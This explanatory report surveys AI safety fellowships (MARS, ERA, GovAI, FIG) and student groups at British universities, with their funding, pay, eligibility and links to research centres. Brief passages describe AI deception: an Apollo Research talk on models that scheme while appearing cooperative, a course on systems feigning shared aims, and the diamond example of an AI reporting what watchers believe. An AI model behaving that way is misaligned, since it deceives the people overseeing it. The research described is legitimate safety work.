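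ERA can pay its fellows because it has had more money than CAISH. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records a grant of £661,720, probably awarded in January 2023. That grant and the £809,000 awarded in January 2024 total about £1.47 million. The known grants to CAISH and Meridian total about £0.9 million, which also has to cover an office and year-round staff.

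Fellows apply to one of three tracks:

- **Technical AI safety** includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work inside, and finding ways to control systems whose aims may differ from those of their operators.
- **AI governance** covers regulation, agreements between countries, and how AI companies govern themselves.
- **Technical AI governance** is about the tools that make rules enforceable. If a law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, for instance, a regulator needs some way to measure that power, ideally without seeing a company's secrets.

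The summer 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks, from 6 July to 11 September, according to ERA. It was two weeks longer than in 2023 or 2025 but still fitted inside the Long Vacation. The next one runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027. ERA offers each fellow a £10,000 stipend, travel, meals during working hours and help with visas. In 2023 fellows also had free accommodation in Cambridge, but ERA does not list this for 2027, so people from elsewhere may have to pay rent out of their stipends.

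The winter fellowship covers almost the whole of Lent Term, so an undergraduate would have to take time off to do it. Anyone aged 18 or over can apply, but undergraduates don't seem to be the main audience. ERA says the fellowship is especially valuable for researchers, professionals who want to bring their expertise to AI, and people changing the direction of their research. The best fellows can go on to paid, full-time research positions of six months or more.

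The first application takes about two hours and is mainly short essays. ERA then interviews roughly the top 20% of applicants, and interviews its favourites a second time. It does not say how many people apply, but a commenter on its 2022 announcement recalled 650 applications for 24 places that year, or just under 4%. If 650 people filled in today's form, it would take them about 1,300 hours in total, or 54 hours per place.

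That commenter thought the 2022 application had been too long, and that applicants who narrowly missed out should at least have received some feedback. Another applicant disagreed, saying that turning a vague idea into a proper research proposal had been useful and would have been even without an offer. The organisers replied that they had made the form long partly to help people explore the field. This is a reasonable defence for students with spare time, but less so for people who have to fill in the form after work.

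### GovAI and the Future Impact Group

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the best-paid route into policy research near Oxford and Cambridge. It takes fellows in London twice a year for about 12 weeks. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* pays a salary of £12,000 for 18 January to 9 April, or £1,000 a week, the same as ERA.

Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a question with their supervisor. They might write a journal article, a report for officials or a newspaper opinion piece. They also attend weekly seminars and ask experts questions, and GovAI encourages them to talk to its staff about jobs.

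GovAI runs a separate track for people who don't want to be researchers. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists past projects such as organising a series of events, designing a course for policymakers and managing a policy campaign. Outside organisations propose some of the work, and in summer 2026 these included the British government's AI Security Institute and an AI governance group at the Oxford Martin School. The track partly overlaps with the generalist bootcamp that OAISI cancelled that year.

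GovAI has no strict degree requirements, but it expects the strongest candidates to have graduate study, research experience or a professional background in a relevant field. Applicants may have to take a 20-minute reasoning test, then a work test at home, then an interview. GovAI pays for the work test, but there is no sign that CAISH pays MARS applicants for the tasks mentors set.

The summer dates are awkward for students. GovAI plans to start its 2027 summer fellowship on 7 June, before term ends at Oxford and Cambridge. Applications closed on 22 November 2026. A second-year student who becomes interested in AI policy at a reading group in November will usually be too late to apply for the following summer.

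The Future Impact Group (FIG) is easier to combine with a degree because its participants work part-time, mostly from home, as research associates for an established researcher. *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship* describes a 12-week programme of eight or more hours a week, with projects on AI governance, technical safety and whether digital minds could be conscious. In an earlier call for applications, FIG said it welcomed everyone from students to mid-career professionals. It also said that participants had written private policy memos for meetings with companies that rent out computing power.

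*FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio* offered a chance to write policy reports with Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, on insurance and legal liability for AI, the concentration of power, and military AI. Participants needed about ten hours a week, and a background in economics, insurance or defence policy could be as useful as one in AI. For a law or economics student, this may be a better first project than MARS, though it has no in-person week. It is unclear whether FIG pays its associates.

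The main programmes, and the Cambridge research assistantships (CASRA), compare as follows:

| Programme | Pay | Hours | Length | Place | Eligibility | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS, July 2026 | None, but expenses covered | 8–15 or more a week | 1 week in person, then 8–10 weeks | Probably Oxford, then remote | Students and professionals | Technical and governance |
| ERA, winter 2027 | £10,000 | Full-time | 10 weeks | Cambridge | Anyone 18 or over | Technical, governance and technical governance |
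| GovAI, winter 2027 | £12,000 | Full-time | 12 weeks | London | No strict requirements, but experience expected | Governance |
| FIG, winter 2025 | Not stated | 8 or more a week | 12 weeks | Mostly remote | Students to mid-career | Governance, technical safety and digital minds |
| CASRA, autumn 2025 | Hourly, rate not stated | 8 a week | One term | Cambridge | Cambridge students with strong technical skills | Technical and some governance |

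### Who can afford to work unpaid?

The 64 to 150 hours of remote work on MARS would be worth about £810 to £1,900 at the British minimum wage for people aged 21 and over, which has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026. A student whose parents can support them over the summer may hardly miss that money, but one who needs a full-time summer job would have to do the research in the evenings and at weekends. Somebody with a job and young children might not manage it at all.

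Full-time fellowships, by contrast, are difficult for people with permanent jobs. A software engineer could keep their job while doing MARS, but would have to resign or take unpaid leave for ERA, and might have no income afterwards. For that person, unpaid part-time work could be the cheaper option. MARS probably works least well for students who have to earn money in the vacation and don't yet have the experience to win a paid fellowship. Nobody seems to have published figures on the backgrounds of MARS participants, so it is hard to say how many such students it loses.

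Paying every MARS participant would be expensive but possible. With 20 projects and teams of two to four, MARS has perhaps 40 to 80 participants. Paying them all the minimum wage for the remote part of one run would cost between £33,000 and £153,000, and there have recently been two runs a year. Meridian's grant of about £239,000 a year is already stretched. CAISH could instead run fewer projects, or offer bursaries to people who could not otherwise take part. If one participant in five needed a bursary, this would cost about £7,000 to £31,000 a run.

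### How many places go to local students?

CAISH has not published this figure for MARS, and ERA and GovAI do not seem to have one either. CAISH advertised in American departments, but the adverts do not show whom the mentors chose. British students may still fill most of the places, or they may now be a small minority.

CAISH has good reasons to recruit from other countries. A mentor with a very specific project is more likely to find the right person in a larger pool of applicants, and a stronger programme should attract better mentors, which helps the local students who get in. But international recruitment also makes it harder for local students to get a place, and flights use money that could be spent on other things. A £600 return ticket from Florida costs about as much as 47 hours' work at the minimum wage.

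Local students have a few advantages, such as priority for CAISH members. When CAISH moved the in-person week to Oxford, it said it was "especially excited" to hear from students there. Comparing the numbers of applications and offers from Oxford, Cambridge, the rest of Britain and abroad would show whether these advantages make much difference. CAISH must already have most of this information from its application forms.

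### Paid work during term

CAISH's research assistantships deal with both problems, because they are paid and only Cambridge students can apply. *Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantships (CASRA)* promised "competitive hourly pay" without naming a rate. Eight hours a week for an eight-week term is 64 hours, the same as the lightest version of the remote work on MARS, and a student could earn at least £810 for those hours at the minimum wage.

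The student also works directly with a professional based in Cambridge, who can notice when a project is going wrong and may later write a reference. But the student has to do the work during term, on top of lectures and coursework, and probably has less freedom to choose the research question than someone leading their own project.

The scheme was also tiny and open only to technical students, so it did not help law or politics students who needed to earn money. In 2025 CAISH was still using an expression-of-interest form to gauge demand, and planned to open full applications in late September. It is unclear how many assistants it appointed, or whether it offered the posts again in 2026.

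### After a first project

People who have finished MARS or ERA may still have no job in the field. In April 2025, Meridian and Cambridge AI Safety Hub ran a week-long Visiting Researcher Programme to help about 30 of them apply to Open Philanthropy, which was offering $40 million for AI safety research. Participants spent two days meeting possible collaborators, formed teams on the third, and then drafted proposals and presented them to experts for criticism. Meridian paid for their travel and accommodation, and invited anyone who won a grant to come back and work from its office.

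A MATS team member doubted that most MATS alumni needed a week of grant-writing. On average, 81% of those who applied for grants to continue their research had already received one or found equivalent contract work at an AI company. Their main difficulties were in other areas, particularly coding ability and the quality of their publications, which a week of grant-writing would not fix.

Olivia, replying for Meridian, mostly accepted this. She said the week was an experiment, organised quickly with existing funding, and that it was also meant to help people find collaborators and to establish Cambridge as a centre for AI safety. MATS alumni may also be unrepresentative, since they have already come through a very competitive programme. Someone whose only experience is a part-time MARS project could well need more help with a proposal.

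Meridian hoped the week would lead to stable, funded positions for visiting researchers, and the longer stays it now offers at least partly achieve that.

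## What ties do the groups have to existential-risk centres at Oxford and Cambridge?

The groups are tied to the centres mostly through individuals. Researchers from the centres lecture, mentor and speak at events, and a few people hold posts at both a group and a centre. No centre is known to run or fund the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) or the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). The only named partnerships were with ERA, the fellowship organisation that grew out of a Cambridge student group, and ERA no longer lists them. The closest neighbours of CAISH and OAISI are non-profits, which a newcomer could easily mistake for parts of the university.

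### Three working centres and one that closed

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats that could wipe out humanity. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an encyclopedia entry. S. M. Amadae, its director since March 2025, is a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page. The centre is still active, but AI is only one of its subjects. In May 2026, the university's news featured its open course on nuclear weapons.

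The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, works only on AI, including its ethics and its effects on society. OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile of one of the centre's developers, describes it as a joint venture with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The centre runs a master's degree in the ethics of AI, so some of the AI ethics students who took CAISH's policy fellowship probably came from there. Both Cambridge centres belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, whose 2026 *People* page lists Stephen Cave as the Leverhulme Centre's academic director and Rachel Adams as its executive director.

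Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the oldest of the four. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its researchers did early work on existential risk, AI alignment, AI governance and other subjects, such as the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It closed on 16 April 2024.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research institution at the university. Its researchers combine technical study of AI with policy analysis, and Robert Trager and Maike Osborne co-direct it. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years for a programme in technical AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. That is about 180 times the total of OAISI's known grants, which came from the same funder. Seven doctoral students joined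 the programme in autumn 2025, and the initiative took on a second office.

### Partnerships and conferences

In January 2026 ERA named the Leverhulme Centre and the Oxford Martin initiative as partners on its website, without explaining what either contributed. By December ERA had rewritten the site and described its partners only as "universities, research institutes, governments and frontier AI organisations". The partnerships may have ended, or ERA may simply have stopped listing them.

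ERA also has an older link to CSER. CSER invited Nandini Shiralkar, who founded ERA in 2021 while studying engineering at Cambridge, to speak at the 2024 Cambridge Festival about how people come to work on global catastrophes. CSER's *Existential Risk Dialogues* describes the event as a fireside chat chaired by CSER's Haydn Belfield. Holding a joint public event is friendly but doesn't commit either organisation to anything further.

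OAISI has come closest to a joint project with a centre at the Technical AI Safety Conference in May 2026, for which it supplied volunteers. The Oxford Martin initiative was one of the two partners behind the conference, along with the company Noeon Research. The programme included:

- Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin initiative, on what it means to understand AI systems
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre, on whether China and the West could cooperate on AI safety
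- Markus Anderljung of GovAI, on regulating the most advanced models
- a panel from the Oxford Martin initiative on recent policy in the United States, China and the European Union

The hall could hold only 300 people, including staff and speakers, but nobody needed research experience to attend. A first-year student could have heard researchers from two of the three surviving centres in one day.

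CAISH's best-documented recent speaker, Richard Moulange, came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank outside the university. Meridian's *CAISH x Cam Biosecurity Hub* advertised his talk on AI and biological weapons. Moulange had been a research manager at ERA, and is presumably the same Richard Moulange who later joined Meridian's board.

### People with more than one post

Formal supervision by the centres is harder to document than speaking. ERA's *About the Fellowship* names the University of Cambridge and GovAI among the places its mentors work, alongside AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute. It doesn't name a department, so the Cambridge mentors could come from CSER, from engineering or from somewhere else entirely. There are firmer records of people who have worked or studied in both worlds:

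| Person | Role in a student group or at ERA | Role in a university centre or course |
|---|---|---|
| Fazl Barez | Former research manager at ERA | Technical director of the Oxford Martin initiative |
| Yannick Mühlhäuser | Hardware strategy lead at ERA | Research affiliate of the Oxford Martin initiative |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | OAISI committee member, 2024–26 | Teaching assistant on Barez's Oxford course |
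| Libby Simmons | Office manager at ERA | Student on Cambridge's master's degree in AI ethics |

ERA appears three times and CAISH not at all. This may be partly because ERA publishes long biographies of its staff, while CAISH's current team is hard to identify. The difference also fits ERA's work, since a full-time fellowship needs research managers who can judge a half-finished project, and such people often have, or soon get, a university post.

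Some people have also studied or worked in both cities. James Lester, OAISI's president in 2025–26, took his first degree at Cambridge and was an ERA fellow there in 2024 before moving to Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran research programmes at FHI in Oxford before moving to Cambridge as executive director of CSER, and later worked at the Leverhulme Centre.

These ties are useful because a committee member who knows a researcher can introduce students to them. They are also fragile. When Farrugia-Roberts finishes his doctorate, OAISI will lose its clearest link to the Oxford Martin initiative unless another member has built one by then.

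### Who works at Trajan House

OAISI held its fourth ARBOx bootcamp at Trajan House, an office building in central Oxford, according to OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4*. The university used to lease about half of the building for FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, another research unit in the philosophy faculty, according to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House* notice. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism (EA) movement, leased the other half.

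CEA has run the whole building since August 2025. The manager's update from the first half of 2026, *Trajan House*, names CEA and Forethought, a non-profit that researches the transition to advanced AI, as the main tenants. FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and GovAI all appear as former occupants. OAISI is among the organisations whose people now have space there, and the others include:

- Coefficient Giving, which has funded OAISI
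- Macroscopic Ventures, a grant-maker where OAISI's former president Rohan Selva-Radov has worked
- 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors
- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk

None of the named tenants of Trajan House is a university existential-risk centre, so a bootcamp there no longer links a student group to one. The shared office that OAISI's grants covered is probably in the same building, although Open Philanthropy did not name the building.

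An ambitious student may find this more useful than space in a university building. The building has a large cafeteria that serves lunch every day, where someone on ARBOx could sit next to a careers adviser or a grantmaker. But CEA looks for tenants whose aims fit its own, so a student who wanted to hear from people who think catastrophic AI risk is overblown would be unlikely to find many at lunch.

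The arrangement also complicates the separation from EA that Oxford's organisers chose in 2022. Some of OAISI's people work in a building that CEA manages, and the building is partly meant for people who want to push "the intellectual boundaries of effective altruism". Cheap, well-run office space is a good enough reason to work there, and OAISI doesn't have to agree with its neighbours. But a student who joined because OAISI was separate from EA might be surprised to learn that some of its people work there.

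In Cambridge, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre are on Mill Lane, and CAISH works from Meridian's office on Sidney Street, a short walk away.

### What FHI's closure changed for students

The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in its closing statement that it had faced "increasing administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces a statement in which the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution.

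The researcher Anders Sandberg, who had worked at FHI for many years, compared FHI to a colourful fish that had outgrown its hole in the reef and upset the neighbours. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warned that his history was neither complete nor unbiased. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, his report concluded that FHI might have needed to put more into university politics and its relations with the faculty.

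These accounts cover staff, ideas and administration. No dated account by an Oxford student seems to describe how the closure affected students, so the effects have to be inferred from what FHI did and when it stopped.

FHI's closure made little difference to students' chances of working there, because the hiring freeze had already left those who graduated in 2021 or 2022 with little prospect of joining. Its effect on informal contact is harder to judge. FHI's researchers could still have met students, given talks or supervised projects until 2024, but there is no record of how often they did.

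Nothing has replaced the breadth of FHI's work. A philosophy student there could study AI alongside human enhancement or the ethics of the far future. The Oxford Martin initiative covers only AI, and its main offer to students is for postgraduates. TSG Lab, an Oxford research group, describes the initiative's technical governance programme as one of the few routes to a fully funded doctorate in the area at Oxford. For someone with a strong technical background who wants to work on AI, this is a better prospect than FHI could offer in its last years.

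Some people from FHI continued their work elsewhere in the university. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin initiative. The initiative's new affiliates in autumn 2025 included Janvi Ahuja, a doctoral student whose biography still named FHI 19 months after it closed.

GovAI had left the university before then. It began at FHI, became an independent organisation and for a time had space in Trajan House. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in London and Washington in 2025, more than in any previous year. GovAI also tried offering shared workspace and networking events at a new London office. An Oxford student interested in AI policy therefore has more fellowships to apply for than in FHI's time, but has to leave Oxford to take one up.

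FHI closed a few months before the students who formed OAISI left the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society, but there is no good evidence that the two events are connected. OAISI does not include FHI's closure among the reasons it gives for its founding, and students had been running a safety group since January 2022, when FHI was still open.

### Courses and rooms in ordinary departments

The strongest link between a student group and teaching at either university is a five-day course that Barez gave in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science in October 2025. Farrugia-Roberts, a member of OAISI's committee, was one of three teaching assistants. Barez's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists lectures from Monday to Thursday and guest speakers on Friday, all open to any Oxford student. The guests listed included Trager, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda, who studies the inner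 workings of language models at Google DeepMind.

The lectures started with the ways an AI system can appear to share its developers' aims when it does not. They then covered training methods, interpretability and monitoring, and finally governance and economics. Each afternoon, doctoral students on a programme in autonomous machines had a practical class. In one, they copied activity between runs of a language model, as ARBOx participants do. To pass, they had to write 1,500 words on one way that alignment can fail.

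The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) reports that the audience was larger than expected but gives no number. Most beginners would have struggled, because Barez expected proficiency in probability and machine learning as well as experience of programming neural networks. The course therefore did not compete with OAISI's introductory fellowship, but it may compete with ARBOx for students who can already train a small network, since they could get several days of expert lectures without applying.

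Cambridge's equivalent is less official. Meridian was named as the host of the language-model course in the engineering department, and there is no sign that the course counted towards a degree. The department may have helped design the course or only provided the room.

A separate body, the UK AI Forum, used the same department for a talk by Bronson Schoen and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. They discussed how to train a model not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. More than 85 people appear to have signed up, according to Meridian's calendar. Two other talks, in a lecture hall at St John's College, had a handful of sign-ups each. One was about checking safety tests without exposing a company's secrets, and the other was about the safety of AI agents already in use.

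The groups' other links to departments are limited to hosting events and advertising programmes. Oxford's computer science department has hosted OAISI's weekly project evenings, and a data-science centre at Cambridge advertised ERA's summer 2026 fellowship to its readers. This help takes little effort and does not mean that a department's academics agree with the groups about AI, but it helps the groups reach technical students who would ignore an email about existential risk.

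### Academics who put other harms first

Some scholars at the same universities think the groups' main concern gets too much attention. An expert comment published in May by the University of Oxford (2023) argued that dwelling on imagined future catastrophes diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing. It gave the example of a recruitment program that favours men for computing jobs because most of the computer experts in its data are men. It also warned that language models make misinformation easier to produce, and noted that Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked human but were usually wrong.

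The second example is now dated. In early 2026, GovAI's director wrote that experienced software engineers were handing more and more of their work to AI. The first example is less dated, because a more capable system can still learn from biased records and may make the bias harder to detect.

More recent criticism from Oxford is less dismissive of catastrophe and more concerned with who benefits from AI. In *AI's existential crisis* (2026), Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, start from the fact that AI companies now warn of existential risks from their own products. They argue that the public pays for this technology and should demand more than promises of economic growth. Earlier, in June 2026, they and two colleagues had argued in *Rethinking EU AI policy* that public subsidies for AI should deliver real wellbeing.

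The difference in priorities also exists inside the existential-risk centres. Amadae, CSER's director, is finishing a book on "computational tyranny", the way digital media increasingly surround people's communication and relationships. This concern is very different from that of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), which writes in its mission statement that a powerful AI with the wrong aims "could be the greatest threat that humanity has ever faced".

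CAISH answers critics implicitly in the same statement, which says that few people are working seriously on the problem despite its size, so one more person makes a large difference. OAISI sends newcomers to an introductory website that addresses the objection directly. *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?*, an article on that site, accepts that bias in AI is real and often reflects the societies that produced the data, but says that people who concentrate on existential risk are not unsympathetic to work on bias.

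That reply doesn't address part of the objection. The 2023 comment was about where attention goes, and a sympathetic person can still spend all of their time on something else. A student who spends 100 hours on a MARS project about AI control can't spend those hours checking recruitment software. CAISH has a stronger argument because it accepts this trade-off and defends one side of it. But its argument depends on catastrophe being reasonably likely, which many of the critics doubt, and on the field still being small, which becomes less true each year as funders pay for more doctorates and fellowships.

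Better tests of AI systems would help with both kinds of harm, because a regulator without reliable tests would have trouble detecting either a biased recruitment system or a deceptive model. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure whether advanced AI is safe. Students can work on such tests without settling the argument first, although they would still have to decide which harm to test for.

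## What do student groups at other British universities do?

Most of the other British groups run a regular discussion, an introductory course and occasional talks. Volunteers organise these activities and borrow much of the teaching material from BlueDot Impact and ARENA. London has several large universities but no student AI safety society as visible as Durham's or Nottingham's, and a non-profit has done much of the organising there.

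### Separate policy courses at Nottingham and Bristol

Nottingham's group, NAISI, runs separate fellowships in technical safety and governance. Zachary Levin organises the technical fellowship. Lloyd Rhodes Brandon, who co-founded the group and is taking a part-time master's degree in policy research, organises the governance fellowship. Rhodes Brandon reports having persuaded several people to pursue careers in AI safety.

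NAISI credits ARENA and BlueDot Impact's alignment course for much of its technical material, and BlueDot's governance course for some of the rest. Its spring 2026 policy course, the Frontier AI Governance Fellowship, has nearly the same name as BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance*, a free online course that takes 40 hours over six days or six weeks. A Nottingham student could therefore learn similar material at home. NAISI's main contribution is probably the company of other students and an organiser who can suggest what to do next.

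With two courses, a law student doesn't have to sit through programming exercises. But NAISI needs a competent teacher for each, and because each has one named organiser, either could stop if that person leaves.

Bristol's group, BAISC, has three reading groups. The core group introduces beginners to the main ideas in policy and technical work. The technical group reads recent research and holds lab sessions, which require some maths and computer science, according to BAISC's *Technical Reading Group*. Members of the policy group read policy briefs, analyse reports and draft their own proposals, as BAISC's *Policy Reading Group* explains. The drafting is useful practice because anyone writing a rule for "advanced AI" has to decide which systems it covers and who will check them.

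BAISC and NAISI describe their aims in identical words and set no strict prerequisites for joining. One group probably copied the other, or both copied a third.

### Dissertations at Durham

The Durham AI Safety Initiative (Durham AISI) lists four student organisers, including a treasurer and a secretary, and two doctoral researchers, one working on law and the other on mechanistic interpretability. An earlier students' union listing, for AI Safety Durham, advertised weekly discussions following a governance syllabus, an alignment syllabus or both, depending on demand. The current group doesn't advertise a separate policy course, but its reading groups have covered papers on governance and law as well as technical research. Anyone can suggest a paper and briefly present it to the others.

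The group also encourages students to write their dissertations on AI safety. A handout from Durham AISI, probably written in October 2025, points them to open problems in interpretability and technical AI governance, and to a broader survey of the field. The handout argues that the field is new enough to have plenty of unexplored questions and not too much to read. Students can also get one-to-one advice from the group, or apply for free mentoring from Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students choose and carry out useful research projects.

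This is a clever way to deal with a shortage of time and mentors. A final-year student has to write a dissertation anyway, and the department provides a supervisor and a deadline. But the supervisor may know little about AI safety, so the outside mentoring could be important.

Durham AISI says its members have published in leading AI and law conferences, taken part in MATS and gone on to study AI ethics at Cambridge. Durham SU, the students' union, repeats these claims in its listing, but the group gives no names, numbers or dates. The publication claim has some support, since a Durham organiser had a paper on testing whether language models are safe for their users at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and at a conference on safe and ethical AI in 2026. But workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, and a doctoral student might well have published in law without the group's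 help.

### A city-wide group in Edinburgh

AI Safety Hub Edinburgh meets on Tuesdays at 6.30pm to discuss a different aspect of AI safety each week. In late 2025 it was also running an in-person introductory fellowship based on BlueDot's alignment syllabus, and planned another for January. It doesn't advertise a policy course.

AI Safety Hub Edinburgh is open to people who aren't students. The Effective Altruism Forum lists it as both a city group and a university group, and the hub invites people to turn up to its advertised events. A local software engineer could join the Tuesday discussion after work and tell undergraduates about the job. Durham AI Safety Initiative was more restrictive on at least one occasion, when its event notice *Speaker* limited a talk by the researcher Ben Harack to members of the university.

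Edinburgh has attracted some very well-known speakers. Its 19 listed past talks include Yoshua Bengio on designing AI that is provably safe and Victoria Krakovna on the main approaches to alignment. Several of the speakers worked in North America, so they presumably spoke by video, as Harack was due to do at Durham. A group far from any research centre can therefore still find an expert to speak for an hour, though finding one to supervise a ten-week project is much harder.

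### Which groups are active in autumn 2026?

No dated event from autumn 2026 appears to be public for any of these groups, so the best evidence comes from earlier in the year or from late 2025:

| Group | Named organisers | Policy teaching | Latest public sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham | Two | Governance fellowship | Governance course in spring 2026; co-founder's profile online in August |
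| Durham | Four students and two doctoral researchers | Within seminars and reading groups | Union listing online in July 2026 |
| Cardiff | None named publicly | Within talks and discussions | Union listing online in August 2026 |
| Bristol | One | Policy reading group | Website online in March 2026 |
| Edinburgh | None named publicly | No separate course | "Active" in a directory in March 2026 |

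The groups at Nottingham, Durham and Cardiff are probably still running. A students' union listing is weak evidence, because it can stay online for months after a society stops meeting. The evidence for Nottingham is slightly stronger, because the group ran a course that spring and a co-founder still described its work in the present tense in August. AI Safety Cardiff University is free to join, and its members can apply for an introductory "Fundamentals Fellowship".

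It is less clear whether other universities have active groups. *In-person AI safety communities* lists no student group at Imperial, University College London (UCL), the London School of Economics (LSE), King's College London, Warwick, Manchester or St Andrews. But it also omits the groups at Bristol and Nottingham, so a group such as the St Andrews hub could still be running. At King's, the Kings AI Reading Group meets online to discuss papers on AI safety and governance, among other subjects. Its most recent announcement was of a summer break in August 2025.

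### Imperial in 2022, and London since

Imperial's effective altruism (EA) society ran one of Britain's busiest AI safety programmes in early 2022. Between 10 and 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing or AI, came to a weekly discussion of safety papers. The society also gave away more than 100 books and held seminars with speakers from DeepMind and OpenAI.

That February, 11 members went on a retreat to work on entries for a research prize on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it has worked out. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's internal calculations may register the theft, but a person watching the screen still sees a diamond. If people train the AI by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to report what they would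 believe and say the diamond is safe. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the true answer.

Francis Rhys Ward, a doctoral student who helped direct the group, also gave a lecture on long-term AI risk in Imperial's AI ethics module, so students who would not have signed up for a safety event could hear about the subject as part of their degree.

Full-time organisers then took on much of the work in London. Around the start of 2024, Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, announced that it was supporting the EA groups at Imperial, UCL, King's and LSE. It thought London's student groups had lacked consistent organisers compared with groups at similar universities. Arcadia also ran Safe AI London, which advertised to technical students at Imperial and UCL. Safe AI London held technical and governance reading groups and a London version of MARS, the mentored research programme.

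Safe AI London later shrank to little more than a website and newsletter. Joe Hardie, a co-director of Arcadia, explained in an interview, probably in mid-2025, that the staff had been focusing on other programmes. These included LASR Labs, the full-time research programme that grew out of the Oxford students' idea.

Two of Arcadia's other programmes were for students. In one, Impact Research Groups, teams of two to four spend eight weeks on a project with a mentor and then present it to judges. The subjects include technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare, according to Arcadia Impact's *Mentoring for IRG*. One recent round had about 40 participants, most of them undergraduates. Hardie said students were very excited about doing real research, but that Arcadia was still working out whether such projects were better for newcomers than reading groups.

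The Orion AI Governance Initiative was for students with a policy background. They spent a full-time week learning how AI works, including some of the mathematics, because Arcadia thought policy degrees neglected this. Most then did a two-week project. Orion also paired students with professional mentors and planned to place two interns at think tanks. In 2025 it gave London policy students far more intensive training than the groups at Durham or Edinburgh advertised, but it is unclear whether it is still running.

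### How general AI societies differ

Many universities also have a general AI society, which teaches people to build or use AI and may have little to do with preventing catastrophes. Warwick AI, for example, teaches Python, neural networks and reinforcement learning, and holds a weekly CodeNight where members work on projects. Its members have built a gesture-controlled drone and a walking robot cat. The society also runs a safety discussion group with EA Warwick.

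Imperial's AI Society is more interested in business. Watts reported in *Perfect forum* that it had almost 700 members and had attracted more than 600 participants to a month-long hackathon. Recent speakers included two technology entrepreneurs and a venture capital investor, and one of the society's chairs hoped to help students become their own bosses.

An AI society's technical content can overlap with a safety group's. In an election statement published by Imperial College Union, candidates to chair the AI Society promised workshops on transformers, which ARBOx also covers, and on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also promised company-backed hackathons and advice sessions for student founders. Students in the society would probably learn RLHF as a way to make a better product, while a safety group would spend more time on how it can go wrong.

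General societies can also address the harms of AI. In a statement published by Students' Union UCL, one candidate to lead UCL's society wanted to connect technical work with ethics and to involve students from art and philosophy. These societies also reach many technical students who would never look for a safety group, as the founders of Oxford's first group found. At Warwick, someone who came to work on the robot cat can try the safety discussion without joining a second society.

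### What the smaller groups borrow, and what they lack

The borrowed courses save volunteers a lot of work. A second-year student starting a reading group doesn't have to decide which of several hundred papers a beginner should read, and can spend the time finding a room and participants.

In 2025 AI Safety Collab offered local groups a more complete package, with an eight-week technical or governance course, templates, facilitator training and optional help with publicity. A four-week project could follow. The organisation reported that 63% of participants in earlier rounds had completed the course and that they rated it 8.9 out of 10, though people who dropped out may not have given a rating. The dates were awkward for British students because the course began on 4 August and finished by the end of September, around when many universities start teaching. No British group is known to have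 taken part.

The groups depend on outside programmes for research. Durham, for example, offers to help students apply to MATS, ERA and SPAR. Relying on these programmes is sensible, since *AI safety university organizing* reported mixed results for groups' own projects. But a student who doesn't get a place may have no other way to do research. At Cambridge, that student could still meet researchers at the Meridian office, or perhaps find part-time work with one of them.

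None of the groups outside Oxford, Cambridge and London appears to have paid staff or its own office. The lack of an office matters least, because groups can use empty university rooms in the evening. They are also short of mentors, which is harder to fix, especially for technical courses, because a group may have only one or two people who can debug a beginner's code, and they are busy with their own degrees.

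### When the committee graduates

A student on a three-year degree who joins a group in the first year can usually help run it for two years at most. If each organiser independently has a 50% chance of leaving at the end of the year, a group with one organiser has a 50% chance of losing its whole leadership, while a group with four has a chance of about 6%. The real risk for a group of four is probably higher, because friends in the same year often start a society together and then graduate at the same time.

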